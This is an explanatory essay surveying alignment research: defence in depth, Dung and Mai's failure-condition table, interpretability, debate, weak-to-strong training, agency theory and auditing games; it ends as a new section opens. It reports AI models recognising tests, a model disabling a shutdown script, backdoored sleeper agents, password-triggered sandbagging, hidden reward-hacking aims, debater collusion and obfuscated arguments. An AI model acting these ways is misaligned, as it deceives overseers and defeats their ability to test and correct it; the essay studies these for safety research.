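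Credit doesn't always go to the first discoverer. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, point out that individual scientists credit whoever they have heard of. Social scientists usually attribute a famous checkerboard model of segregation to Thomas Schelling, although James Sakoda had published a more general version slightly earlier and had begun work on it about twenty years before that. In Rubin and Schneider's model, well-connected people accumulate prestige that others have earned, and researchers may then divide themselves badly between projects.

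The incentive also works only if people know what everybody else is doing. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easy project and a harder one that needed more people. Both projects had the same maximum chance of success, and scientists expected rewards in proportion to what they added. When all the scientists could see one another's choices, most chose the harder project, which was the right division for a community of that size. Muldoon and Weisberg then limited how far each scientist could see on a surface where distance represented difficulty of communication. With a range of 12 units or less, half the range needed to see everyone, a majority chose the easy project, because a scientist who sees only a few colleagues will think that it is short of people. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the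 harder one.

John Wentworth blamed a similar drift in alignment research on the hard problems being difficult and not giving quick results. The simulation suggests that some of the drift could come from researchers not knowing who is working on what, even if they are capable and don't particularly prefer easy work. If so, a yearly list of who is working on what, such as Arb Research's, could improve the division of labour at very little cost.

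### How much should rivals tell one another?

Researchers who share everything may also agree too soon. Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, describes four medical researchers who know an old treatment well and are unsure about a new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the two who favour it try it. Suppose it is better, but both get slightly discouraging results, of a kind that is 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse. There is a 16 per cent chance of this. If all four share the results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody tries the new treatment again, so no new evidence can correct the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have run another trial.

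Zollman simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In each round, the scientists used whichever treatment they thought better, looked at their own results and their neighbours', and updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Some groups formed a ring in which everyone had two neighbours, some added one person connected to everybody in the ring, and in others everyone saw all the results. The rings found the better treatment most often and the fully connected groups least often. With ten scientists, and success rates of 0.5 for the old treatment and 0.501 for the new one, rings found it about 97 per cent of the time and fully connected groups about 89 per cent.

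A run of bad luck in a ring discourages only a few people, and others carry on long enough to correct the mistake. The disadvantage is that good results also spread slowly. Zollman later found that stubbornness can have the same benefit as poor communication, because people with extreme initial beliefs take longer to abandon them. This benefit depends on their giving up eventually.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a much wider range of settings and found the effect only on hard problems. In groups of ten, with each scientist running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment's success rate was 0.51 and disappeared at 0.525. The advantage is larger when scientists collect little data between updates, and smaller when there are more scientists. With 100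 scientists and success rates of 0.5 and 0.501, the ring always found the better treatment, and the fully connected group found it 99.12 per cent of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

They never saw fully connected groups do better in this model, but a small change to it can reverse the result. Zollman and Erich Kummerfeld had studied scientists who sometimes test the option that looks worse. If they do this often enough, communication helps, because unpopular options get tested even when everyone shares their results. In another model, some participants only want to push their own view, and well-connected communities again do better. This model seems relevant to any field where companies study the safety of their own products.

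What people share also matters. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and announce which colour they think is more common. If you draw two blue and one red after three people have said "red", you can reasonably say "red" too, and everyone after you will do the same, even if most of them draw mostly blue. The group goes wrong because people hear one another's conclusions without seeing the marbles. Zollman reviews this and many other models and finds no simple relation between how connected a group is and how accurate its beliefs are.

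Alignment may well be a hard problem in the relevant sense, because differences between methods are small or hard to measure and many agendas have only a few people. But the simulated scientists all agree on what counts as a cured patient, and they can test for as long as they need. A field that expects very capable AI soon can't easily wait a hundred times as long for one more percentage point of reliability. It would make more sense to copy Kummerfeld and Zollman's explorers by sharing results freely and deliberately keeping a few people on unpopular approaches.

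### Research bets and layers of protection

People often defend variety in alignment by saying that we shouldn't put all our eggs in one basket, but this covers two different arguments. In research, one success may be enough. Ten independent projects with a 10 per cent chance each give a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, since

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx0.65$$

That would be a good result for a research programme. If all ten fail, the researchers have lost time and money, but they may be able to try something else.

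The other argument is about protecting people from a particular AI system. A company uses several methods at once, so that harm follows only if all of them fail. Engineers call this defence in depth, and often picture the methods as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes must line up for an accident to happen. Nuclear plants combine reliable equipment with monitoring and emergency plans for the same reason. A 35 per cent chance that every method fails would be far too high here.

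Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use a simple calculation to explain the appeal of layers. Ten methods that each fail with probability 0.1, independently of one another, all fail together with probability

$$0.1^{10}=10^{-10}$$

or one in ten billion. If instead they always fail in the same circumstances, the probability that all ten fail is 0.1, exactly as it would be with one method. The whole benefit depends on independence.

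Real cases are somewhere in between. Let c be the probability of a common cause, meaning a condition under which every method fails. If this condition doesn't arise, let each of the n methods fail independently with probability p. The probability that all of them fail is then

$$P=c+(1-c)\,p^n$$

Suppose p is 0.1 and there is a one per cent chance of a common cause, such as the AI having learned to recognise every kind of test.

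| Number of methods | All fail, if c = 0 | All fail, if c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0199 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.01099 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0100000001 |

With ten methods, total failure is a hundred million times as likely as it would be without the common cause, even though that cause is rare. After the third method, adding more of the same kind barely reduces the risk of total failure. Halving c, the probability of the common cause, would reduce it far more.

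A fairly poor method can therefore be worth more than a good one. Suppose a company with three of these methods can add a fourth. One candidate fails only 5 per cent of the time in normal conditions but is vulnerable to the same common cause, so adding it lowers the probability of total failure from 1.10 to 1.00 per cent. Another fails 30 per cent of the time but is unaffected by the common cause, so adding it lowers the probability to 0.33 per cent. Researchers who compare methods only by their average performance would choose the first candidate, even though the second reduces the risk more.

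The formula also assumes that the company acts on a warning from any single method. In the earlier example of the AI that runs a company's servers, the second model kept flagging changes while the probe found nothing. If each method independently misses 10 per cent of harmful changes, the company misses 1 per cent when it intervenes on either alarm. If it waits until both agree, it misses 19 per cent, which is worse than using one method alone. However, acting on every alarm also means acting on more false ones. If ten methods each wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless changes, again independently, about 40 per cent of harmless changes would set off at least one alarm, and engineers would soon be tempted to ignore the alarms.

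### Which alignment methods fail together?

Dung and Mai tried to work out how much the failures of existing alignment methods overlap. They chose seven methods. Debate and weak-to-strong generalization are familiar from earlier. The others are:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where another model does the rating according to written principles.
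- Representation engineering, where researchers find patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals to pursue in the world.
- Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), where a person breaks a task into parts for weaker AIs to solve, trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats the process.

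They then asked which of seven conditions could make each method fail. In the table, "yes" means they judged the method vulnerable, and a question mark means they found the answer unclear.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | IDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the cost of safety | | | | ? | | yes | yes |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | yes | yes | yes | yes | | ? | |
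| Models become deceptive early in training | yes | yes | yes | | yes | | |
| AI systems collude | | yes | yes | yes | | ? | |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | yes | yes | yes | yes | | | |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | | | |
| Alignment training generalizes dangerously | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | | yes |

The last weakness is the most widely shared. Six of the seven methods train or adjust a neural network in situations that developers can arrange, and depend on the good behaviour carrying over to situations that they can't. Scientist AI differs most from the rest. Its designers hope to avoid the problem by building a system without goals, so it has no alignment training to generalize. Its one definite weakness in the table is that it would probably be less capable than its competitors for some time.

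RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have nearly identical columns in the table. The only difference is that RLHF isn't exposed to collusion between AI systems, because its ratings come directly from people. All three are cheap and easy to add to companies' existing training methods. A company that used all three might look well protected, but a model that learned to feign good behaviour early in training could defeat them all.

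Dung and Mai think debate and representation engineering would make a better pair. Two debaters might collude against the judge, and if they were capable enough, people would be no better at judging their arguments than gorillas would be at judging ours. Representation engineering doesn't depend on a judge. An AI that was already deceptive might have learned to mislead anyone inspecting its activations, but an honest opponent in a debate could still expose it. According to the table, only dangerous generalization would make both fail.

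A table of separate conditions somewhat understates the risk, because the conditions can occur together. If a model is deceptive and also colludes with its opponent, the deception could defeat representation engineering while the collusion defeats debate. The two conditions are also related, since a model that hides its aims from people has an obvious reason to cooperate with another model that shares them.

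Some of the individual judgements are also disputable. Dung and Mai expect representation engineering to keep working however capable a system becomes, because it acts on whatever circuits produce the behaviour. But if a much more capable system represented honesty in a way that researchers couldn't find, the method would have nothing to act on. In a few places their text and table don't match. The text says that IDA may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table lists neither as a problem for it. The text also says that extreme capabilities are a failure condition for Scientist AI, but the table marks this as unclear. Revising these judgements would make the two methods that look safest in the table look somewhat less safe.

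The table's larger limitation is its lack of probabilities. A "yes" may mean a remote possibility or a likely one, and counting entries treats them alike. Dung and Mai present the analysis as exploratory and don't claim their lists are complete. They deliberately left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which might fail in different ways from training methods. They also considered no work from the theory of agency, so the table can't show whether that camp would add an independent layer. Its researchers would first have to produce a method that someone could apply to a model.

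There is some experimental evidence that alignment methods fail together. Dung and Mai report that Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with a hidden "backdoor", which made them misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour and adversarial training (on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour) could all leave the backdoor in place. A company that counted these as three independent layers would have badly overestimated its protection against this kind of flaw.

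A company also can't add every method in the table to the same system. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering fit today's training, in which a model acquires most of its abilities first and developers shape its behaviour afterwards. Debate and IDA are meant for systems that acquire their abilities and alignment together, and Scientist AI needs an entirely new design. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some methods in reserve for when conditions change. For example, if ordinary training began to produce models that resist being shut down, developers would benefit from already having a way to train models that don't. Such a method could be worth pursuing for years before anyone used it, and it wouldn't have to be compatible with the methods it replaced.

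## What does each approach to alignment count as evidence?

The probabilities missing from Dung and Mai's table would have to come from the camps' own research, and each camp collects a different kind of evidence. Interpretability researchers may report how much of a network's behaviour a small set of components explains. Oversight researchers report how often a judge reaches the right answer, and theorists offer proofs.

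### Explaining the whole network

The strictest standard in interpretability is that an explanation should be able to replace what it explains. Researchers look for a circuit, a small set of connected components that produces some behaviour. To test it, they fix every other component's output at its average value and check whether the model can still do the task. They also switch off the circuit, which should make the model fail.

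In 2022 researchers found such a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. It had more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words, and it left the model's neurons unexplained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made the task easier by training new models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by one of the OpenAI researchers behind this work, reports that half a dozen neurons and attention channels are now enough to explain a behaviour of similar complexity, whereas a single attention head in the 2022 circuit had 64 such channels. However, Gao and colleagues found that making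 the weights sparser also makes a model less capable. So far the method explains models built for the purpose, and nobody has extended it to the models that companies sell.

The essay compares full understanding to a programmer's debugger. A programmer without one adds print statements and learns a little from each run, while a debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. The essay also concedes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker tests and try to work up to the strict ones. That's a reasonable way to pursue an idea, but it means a very bad score doesn't count as failure yet.

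One reader objected that the goal is unattainable because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. This is made harder by the fact that when researchers switch off one component, others sometimes take over its function.

### The pragmatic alternative

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up its earlier goal of full reverse-engineering. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) recommends starting from a problem that matters for safety, choosing a measurable proxy task on today's models, and trying the simplest methods first. The team checks after about two weeks whether an idea has produced anything.

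Nanda's main example comes from Anthropic. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model misbehaved in 0 per cent of the company's alignment tests because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers recorded the model's activations on prompts that described a test and on prompts that described a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activations as it worked. The rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent. In his view, years of work on reverse-engineering had contributed nothing to this method. The original 0 per cent was misleading, but 8 per cent may not be the true rate either, since the subtraction may have removed only part of the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

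Sometimes the simplest method doesn't involve a model's internals. Nanda's team studied a case in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. They read its written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

*Pragmatic interpretability* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) estimated that 30 to 60 people worked full-time on the pragmatic programme, far fewer than on reverse-engineering. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved towards this programme. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team, which had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because Anthropic needs to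 investigate real misbehaviour by its models.

### The test that sparse autoencoders lost

Nanda's team changed course partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to split a model's activity into separate concepts. If x is the list of activations at one point in the model, the autoencoder approximates it as

$$x \approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

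Each d_i is a fixed pattern of activity, called a latent, that may correspond to a concept, and f_i(x) is how strongly it is present. The vector b is a constant. Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce x accurately while keeping nearly all the f_i at zero, then look at the texts that activate each latent and try to name the concept.

Nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, so there is nothing to check the names against. For much of 2024, Nanda's team tried to improve the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity without learning whether the tool was useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, then tried using it to detect whether a user's prompt to the model Gemma 2 had a harmful aim, including when the user had added a "jailbreak", text designed to get round the model's refusals. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others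 that came from different sources and used different jailbreaks.

They expected sparse autoencoders to do well on the unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that could use only a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to learn accidental features of the training data. They compared this detector with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations.

The linear probe ranked the harmful prompt above the harmless one in more than 99.9 per cent of pairs from the unfamiliar set. A detector using a single autoencoder latent couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. The team had predicted the opposite. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

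The autoencoders did help in another way. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating the two kinds of prompt seemed to respond to question marks. All the questions in the training data were harmless, so a detector could have scored well just by looking for question marks. The team removed this clue and others like it before the final comparison, and the removal improved the linear probe too.

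In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples. Autoencoders won on some datasets, but the researchers found no way to consistently improve a set of ordinary methods by adding them. They also found that simpler tools could reveal flaws in datasets.

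Google DeepMind's team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority as a result. Few alignment groups have changed direction so publicly after a poor test result. It's hard to tell from the test what went wrong. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have done poorly. Or these autoencoders may have learned the concepts badly. Smith and colleagues think both may have contributed. Nanda concludes that autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but that simpler tools work better when they do.

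### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In 2023 a project at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

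Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that he and others had misread the evidence. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated jobs began with one job and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

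The earlier figure of 1.7 per cent and the later one of 90 per cent aren't directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the definition of one job all changed. Cammarata says the figure depends on where one draws the line. An imaginative reader can find a link between almost any two things, so a better test is whether a description of a neuron predicts what it will do next. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, applied such tests and found neurons "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable".

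"Sparse" here means that only a few neurons matter for each word or piece of a word. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of one model, set the rest to zero, and found that its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous critic inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep to limit the error to the same rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons. Even if each neuron is readable, a full account of how a large model chooses one word could be too long for anyone to read.

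In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the Gospel of John and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that changing a single fact usually meant changing many neurons.

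Their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used the pragmatic standard. The selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as sparse autoencoders had. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, without needing any training.

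Readable neurons wouldn't make the whole network readable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that something like superposition does occur in the shared channel that carries information between layers. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions another common assumption, that a direction in a model's activations corresponds to a concept. He made a single steering vector (a pattern that researchers add to the activations) that produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths. This result is also awkward for the pragmatists, since steering is one of their main tools. They can reply that they only need steering to work on the current task, but then they have less reason to expect it to work on the next task.

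These disputes now have financial stakes too. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### When does an honest argument win?

Oversight researchers count a procedure as successful if it helps a judge reach correct answers that the judge couldn't have reached alone. They test this with questions whose answers they know and a judge who lacks something needed to answer them, such as the text the questions are about.

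The case for debate began with a theorem. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, compared debate to a two-player game in which a judge sees only the end. Suppose someone wants to know whether White can force a win within ten moves when there are always about 30 legal moves. There are 30¹⁰ possible lines of play, or about 590 trillion, but the judge needs to see only one. One debater claims that White wins and plays White, and the other plays Black. If both play perfectly, the final position shows who was right.

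A judge who can do only a modest amount of checking can verify the answer to any problem in the complexity class NP if one AI supplies a proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes many two-player games and that most computer scientists believe is much larger than NP. The theorem also assumes that the judge never errs about the final step. It doesn't show that people are good enough judges, or that training will produce debaters anywhere near perfect.

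In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a way for a dishonest debater to win, which they called obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater presents an argument with, say, 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but has only a 1 per cent chance of challenging the false step. It can protest that the argument contains a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

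Arb Research lists a 2025 answer by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Irving, prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into steps. Another, the estimator, gives each step a probability, and the prover must then pick a step and say whether its probability is too high or too low. If a 100-step argument has a flaw the estimator can't find, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99 per cent. If the steps are independent, these estimates give the argument only a 37 per cent chance of being sound, so the estimator hasn't conceded the conclusion. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't exploit any particular estimate. The method's guarantee covers only questions that have a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its steps. Nobody knows how many of the questions that matter in AI research have such an argument.

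### What happens when people and models judge debates

Experiments have been fairly encouraging when the debaters can see something that the judge can't. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a story that only the models could read. Human judges got 88 per cent right, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate. Weaker models judging the debates improved from 48 to 76 per cent. Judges also became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, as supporters of debate had hoped.

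Hiding a text from the judge is an easy way to give debaters more knowledge, but it may be the wrong test for a future AI whose advantage might be in skill. Debaters can share the hidden knowledge by quoting the relevant passage, but they can't pass on skill that way. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model. Debate still beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. But consultancy is easy to beat, because an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time isn't much help. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped where there was a hidden text and gave mixed results elsewhere.

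In a 2025 experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people judged factual claims about Covid-19 and climate change, on which they already had opinions, after hearing from either one AI adviser or two opposed ones. Debate made them 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate. The gain was as high as 15.2 points for people with mainstream views, but only 4.7 for sceptics. So a judge's beliefs may limit how much debate helps, even when the evidence is easy to understand.

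How well oversight will work as the gap in ability grows is harder to measure. Joshua Engels and Subhash Kantamneni, who had also tested sparse autoencoders, worked with two colleagues to rate models as overseers and as opponents on the Elo scale used in chess. They considered an opponent rated 400 points above the overseer, a gap that in chess gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91 per cent. They estimated that oversight, even with the best chain of intermediate overseers, would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in a debate game and between 9 and 14 per cent of the time in three other games, one of which involved finding a backdoor in computer code.

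Researchers who want to rely on debate also need to explain why a good score would mean that a deployed system is safe. Marie Davidsen Buhl, Irving and two colleagues sketched such an argument in 2025 for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. Researchers using the argument would have to show that the AI has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest once in use, and that its work can tolerate a few errors. The experiments so far mainly test the link between debate and truth, and provide little evidence about whether the AI would stay honest.

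Some oversight also relies on reading a model's written reasoning, which, as Lindsey notes, is becoming a less complete guide to what models do.

### A weak supervisor and a strong student

Weak-to-strong training has its own measure of success. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model on a task, used its answers, mistakes included, to train a much larger model, and compared the result with the same large model trained on correct answers. They scored it by the performance gap recovered:

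$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60 per cent right, the ceiling is 90 per cent and the student gets 84 per cent, the student has recovered 80 per cent of the gap. A score of zero would mean that the student had only learned to copy its supervisor.

Burns and colleagues used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4. They measured how much of the gap this closed between the weak model's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. With an extra training term that favoured GPT-4's own confident answers, it closed nearly 80 per cent of the gap on language tasks. Presumably GPT-4 already had the relevant concepts, and the weak labels only had to indicate which one to use. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, the stronger models usually closed only about 10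 per cent of the gap. This is a problem because companies train chatbots on such predictions.

Burns and colleagues also explained why a good score might not carry over to people supervising a superhuman model. The odd mistakes of a small network may have been hard for GPT-4 to imitate, but a future model trained on billions of pages of human writing could be very good at imitating human mistakes, and might learn to give the answer its supervisors would think correct. The experiment also used tasks that people can do, and human answers to similar tasks were probably in GPT-4's training data.

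### What a theorem about agents can establish

Theorists of agency state assumptions about an agent and its surroundings and prove what follows, so they don't need a model to test. If the proof is correct, the result holds for every system that meets the assumptions, including systems nobody has built, an assurance that experiments on today's models can't provide.

In 2025, Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that a sufficiently general agent must contain a world model, meaning information that predicts how its surroundings respond to its actions. Some researchers had hoped to build capable agents that only react to what they see.

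The proof relies on giving the agent a series of choices. Suppose that pushing a sticky door opens it with probability P, and someone wants to find P by watching the agent. They give it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: press a left button and then open the door at most k times in n pushes, or press a right button and then open it more than k times. The button it presses first shows which result it treats as more likely. If P is 0.3 and n is 100, a good agent presses right when k is 10 and left when k is 50, switching at around 30. Dividing the switching point by n gives an estimate of P.

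The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal of up to n steps, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. One of the two options always has a probability of at least a half, so the agent can't choose one with a probability below (1 − δ)/2. This limits how far from the true value it can switch. The error in the estimate P̂ is at most

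$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the limit is:

| Longest goal (n) | Largest possible error in P |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model. The formula gives no limit for an agent that looks only one step ahead, and Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent may need no world model.

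The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent can see everything relevant and can reach any state from any other. A language model that runs a company's servers sees only part of its environment, and the software and people around it keep changing. The theorem also requires the agent to be competent at every goal up to the given length, which nobody has shown for a real system. But Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models from simulated agents that failed at some goals, so the conclusion may hold under weaker assumptions than the proof requires.

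Even if a real system met all the assumptions, an interpretability team couldn't use the theorem to work out where in the network to probe. The theorem shows that someone who asks the right questions can recover a world model from the agent's choices, much as a teacher can learn what a student knows from exam answers. The network might store that information in a form that no current tool can read. The theorem also doesn't cover the agent's goals, which were what worried the engineer who suspected the server model.

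### When theorists dispute the assumptions

Theorists argue mainly about whether a proof's assumptions describe the systems that people will build, because they rarely disagree for long about whether the proof is valid. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that for most possible goals, the best strategy tends to keep options open. For example, suppose an agent can either let people switch it off or carry on to one of three other outcomes. A random ranking of the four outcomes puts one of the other three first 75 per cent of the time, so avoiding shutdown is usually the best strategy. Many people cited the theorem as evidence that AI would seek power. Turner later wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper, because it could mislead people into thinking that optimal strategies are a good guide to what training produces.

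Researchers have disputed for longer whether capable agents will act as if they were maximizing a single measure of value. Suppose an agent prefers tea with honey to plain tea but has no preference between either of them and coffee. It might trade tea with honey for coffee, then coffee for plain tea, and end up with a drink it likes less than the one it started with. Many theorists concluded that a capable agent would avoid such losses by forming a preference between every pair of options. Such an agent will usually prefer either staying on or being switched off, and so has a reason to influence which one happens.

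The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023 that the agent can avoid the loss more simply, by never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down. He wants to use this gap to design agents that have no preference between being switched off sooner and later. John Wentworth and David Lorell replied that an agent with missing preferences resembles a committee whose members each hold a veto. The members could all expect to gain by agreeing in advance on a way to fill in the missing preferences, so the agent might fill them in over time. Thornley and colleagues have since trained simple agents in small simulated worlds to behave roughly as he proposed. This shows that such agents are possible, but the ones they trained are far too simple to test whether a more capable agent would change its own preferences.

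### What would count as failure

Pragmatic interpretability has the strictest rule for evidence in practice, because a method fails if a simpler one works equally well. Theorems are the hardest to refute with evidence, because a real system that behaves differently than the theorem predicts only shows that one of the assumptions didn't hold.

| Approach | What researchers measure | On which systems | What would count as failure |
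|---|---|---|---|
| Full reverse-engineering | Whether an explanation can stand in for part of a network | Small or specially trained models, and lately neurons in large open ones | The model stops working when the explanation replaces the original part |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Results on a task relevant to safety, compared with simpler methods | Current commercial and open models | A simpler method does just as well |
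| Debate | How often a judge reaches the right answer | Current models, on questions with known answers | Judges do no better than they would alone, or better debaters make them less accurate |
| Weak-to-strong training | The share of the performance gap that the student recovers | Pairs of existing models of different sizes | The student does no better than its supervisor |
| Theory of agency | Whether a conclusion follows from stated assumptions | Mathematical descriptions of agents | Someone finds an error in the proof, or a counterexample that meets the assumptions |

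## Can rival approaches to alignment be put to the same test?

Most of the camps' own experiments can't settle disputes between them. For example, a debate judge's accuracy doesn't show whether a probe works. Researchers have come closest to a shared test with auditing games, in which one group secretly trains a model to have a bad habit or aim and another group tries to find out what it is.

### Looking for a planted goal

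Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in early 2025. They made up a list of errors that might occur in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One such error was giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained a language model on invented documents describing these errors, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others it had only read about, which suggested it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model. They also trained it to hide this aim.

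Four teams then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data all found the aim, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) mentions that sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped. This is limited evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which contained documents describing the errors. Such documents probably wouldn't exist for an AI that acquired a bad aim by accident.

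Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They work at Anthropic, the research group FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team trained five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the team gave them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

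The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, the same number they would have got by accusing every model.

Reading transcripts and changing prompts failed because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model. Probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered them. The most effective method was to train a model briefly on one correct answer to a test question. This restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, though it also improved some honest models, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues had only one team of auditors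 and ten models, including five from a practice game, so they don't offer error rates.

### When the auditor is an AI

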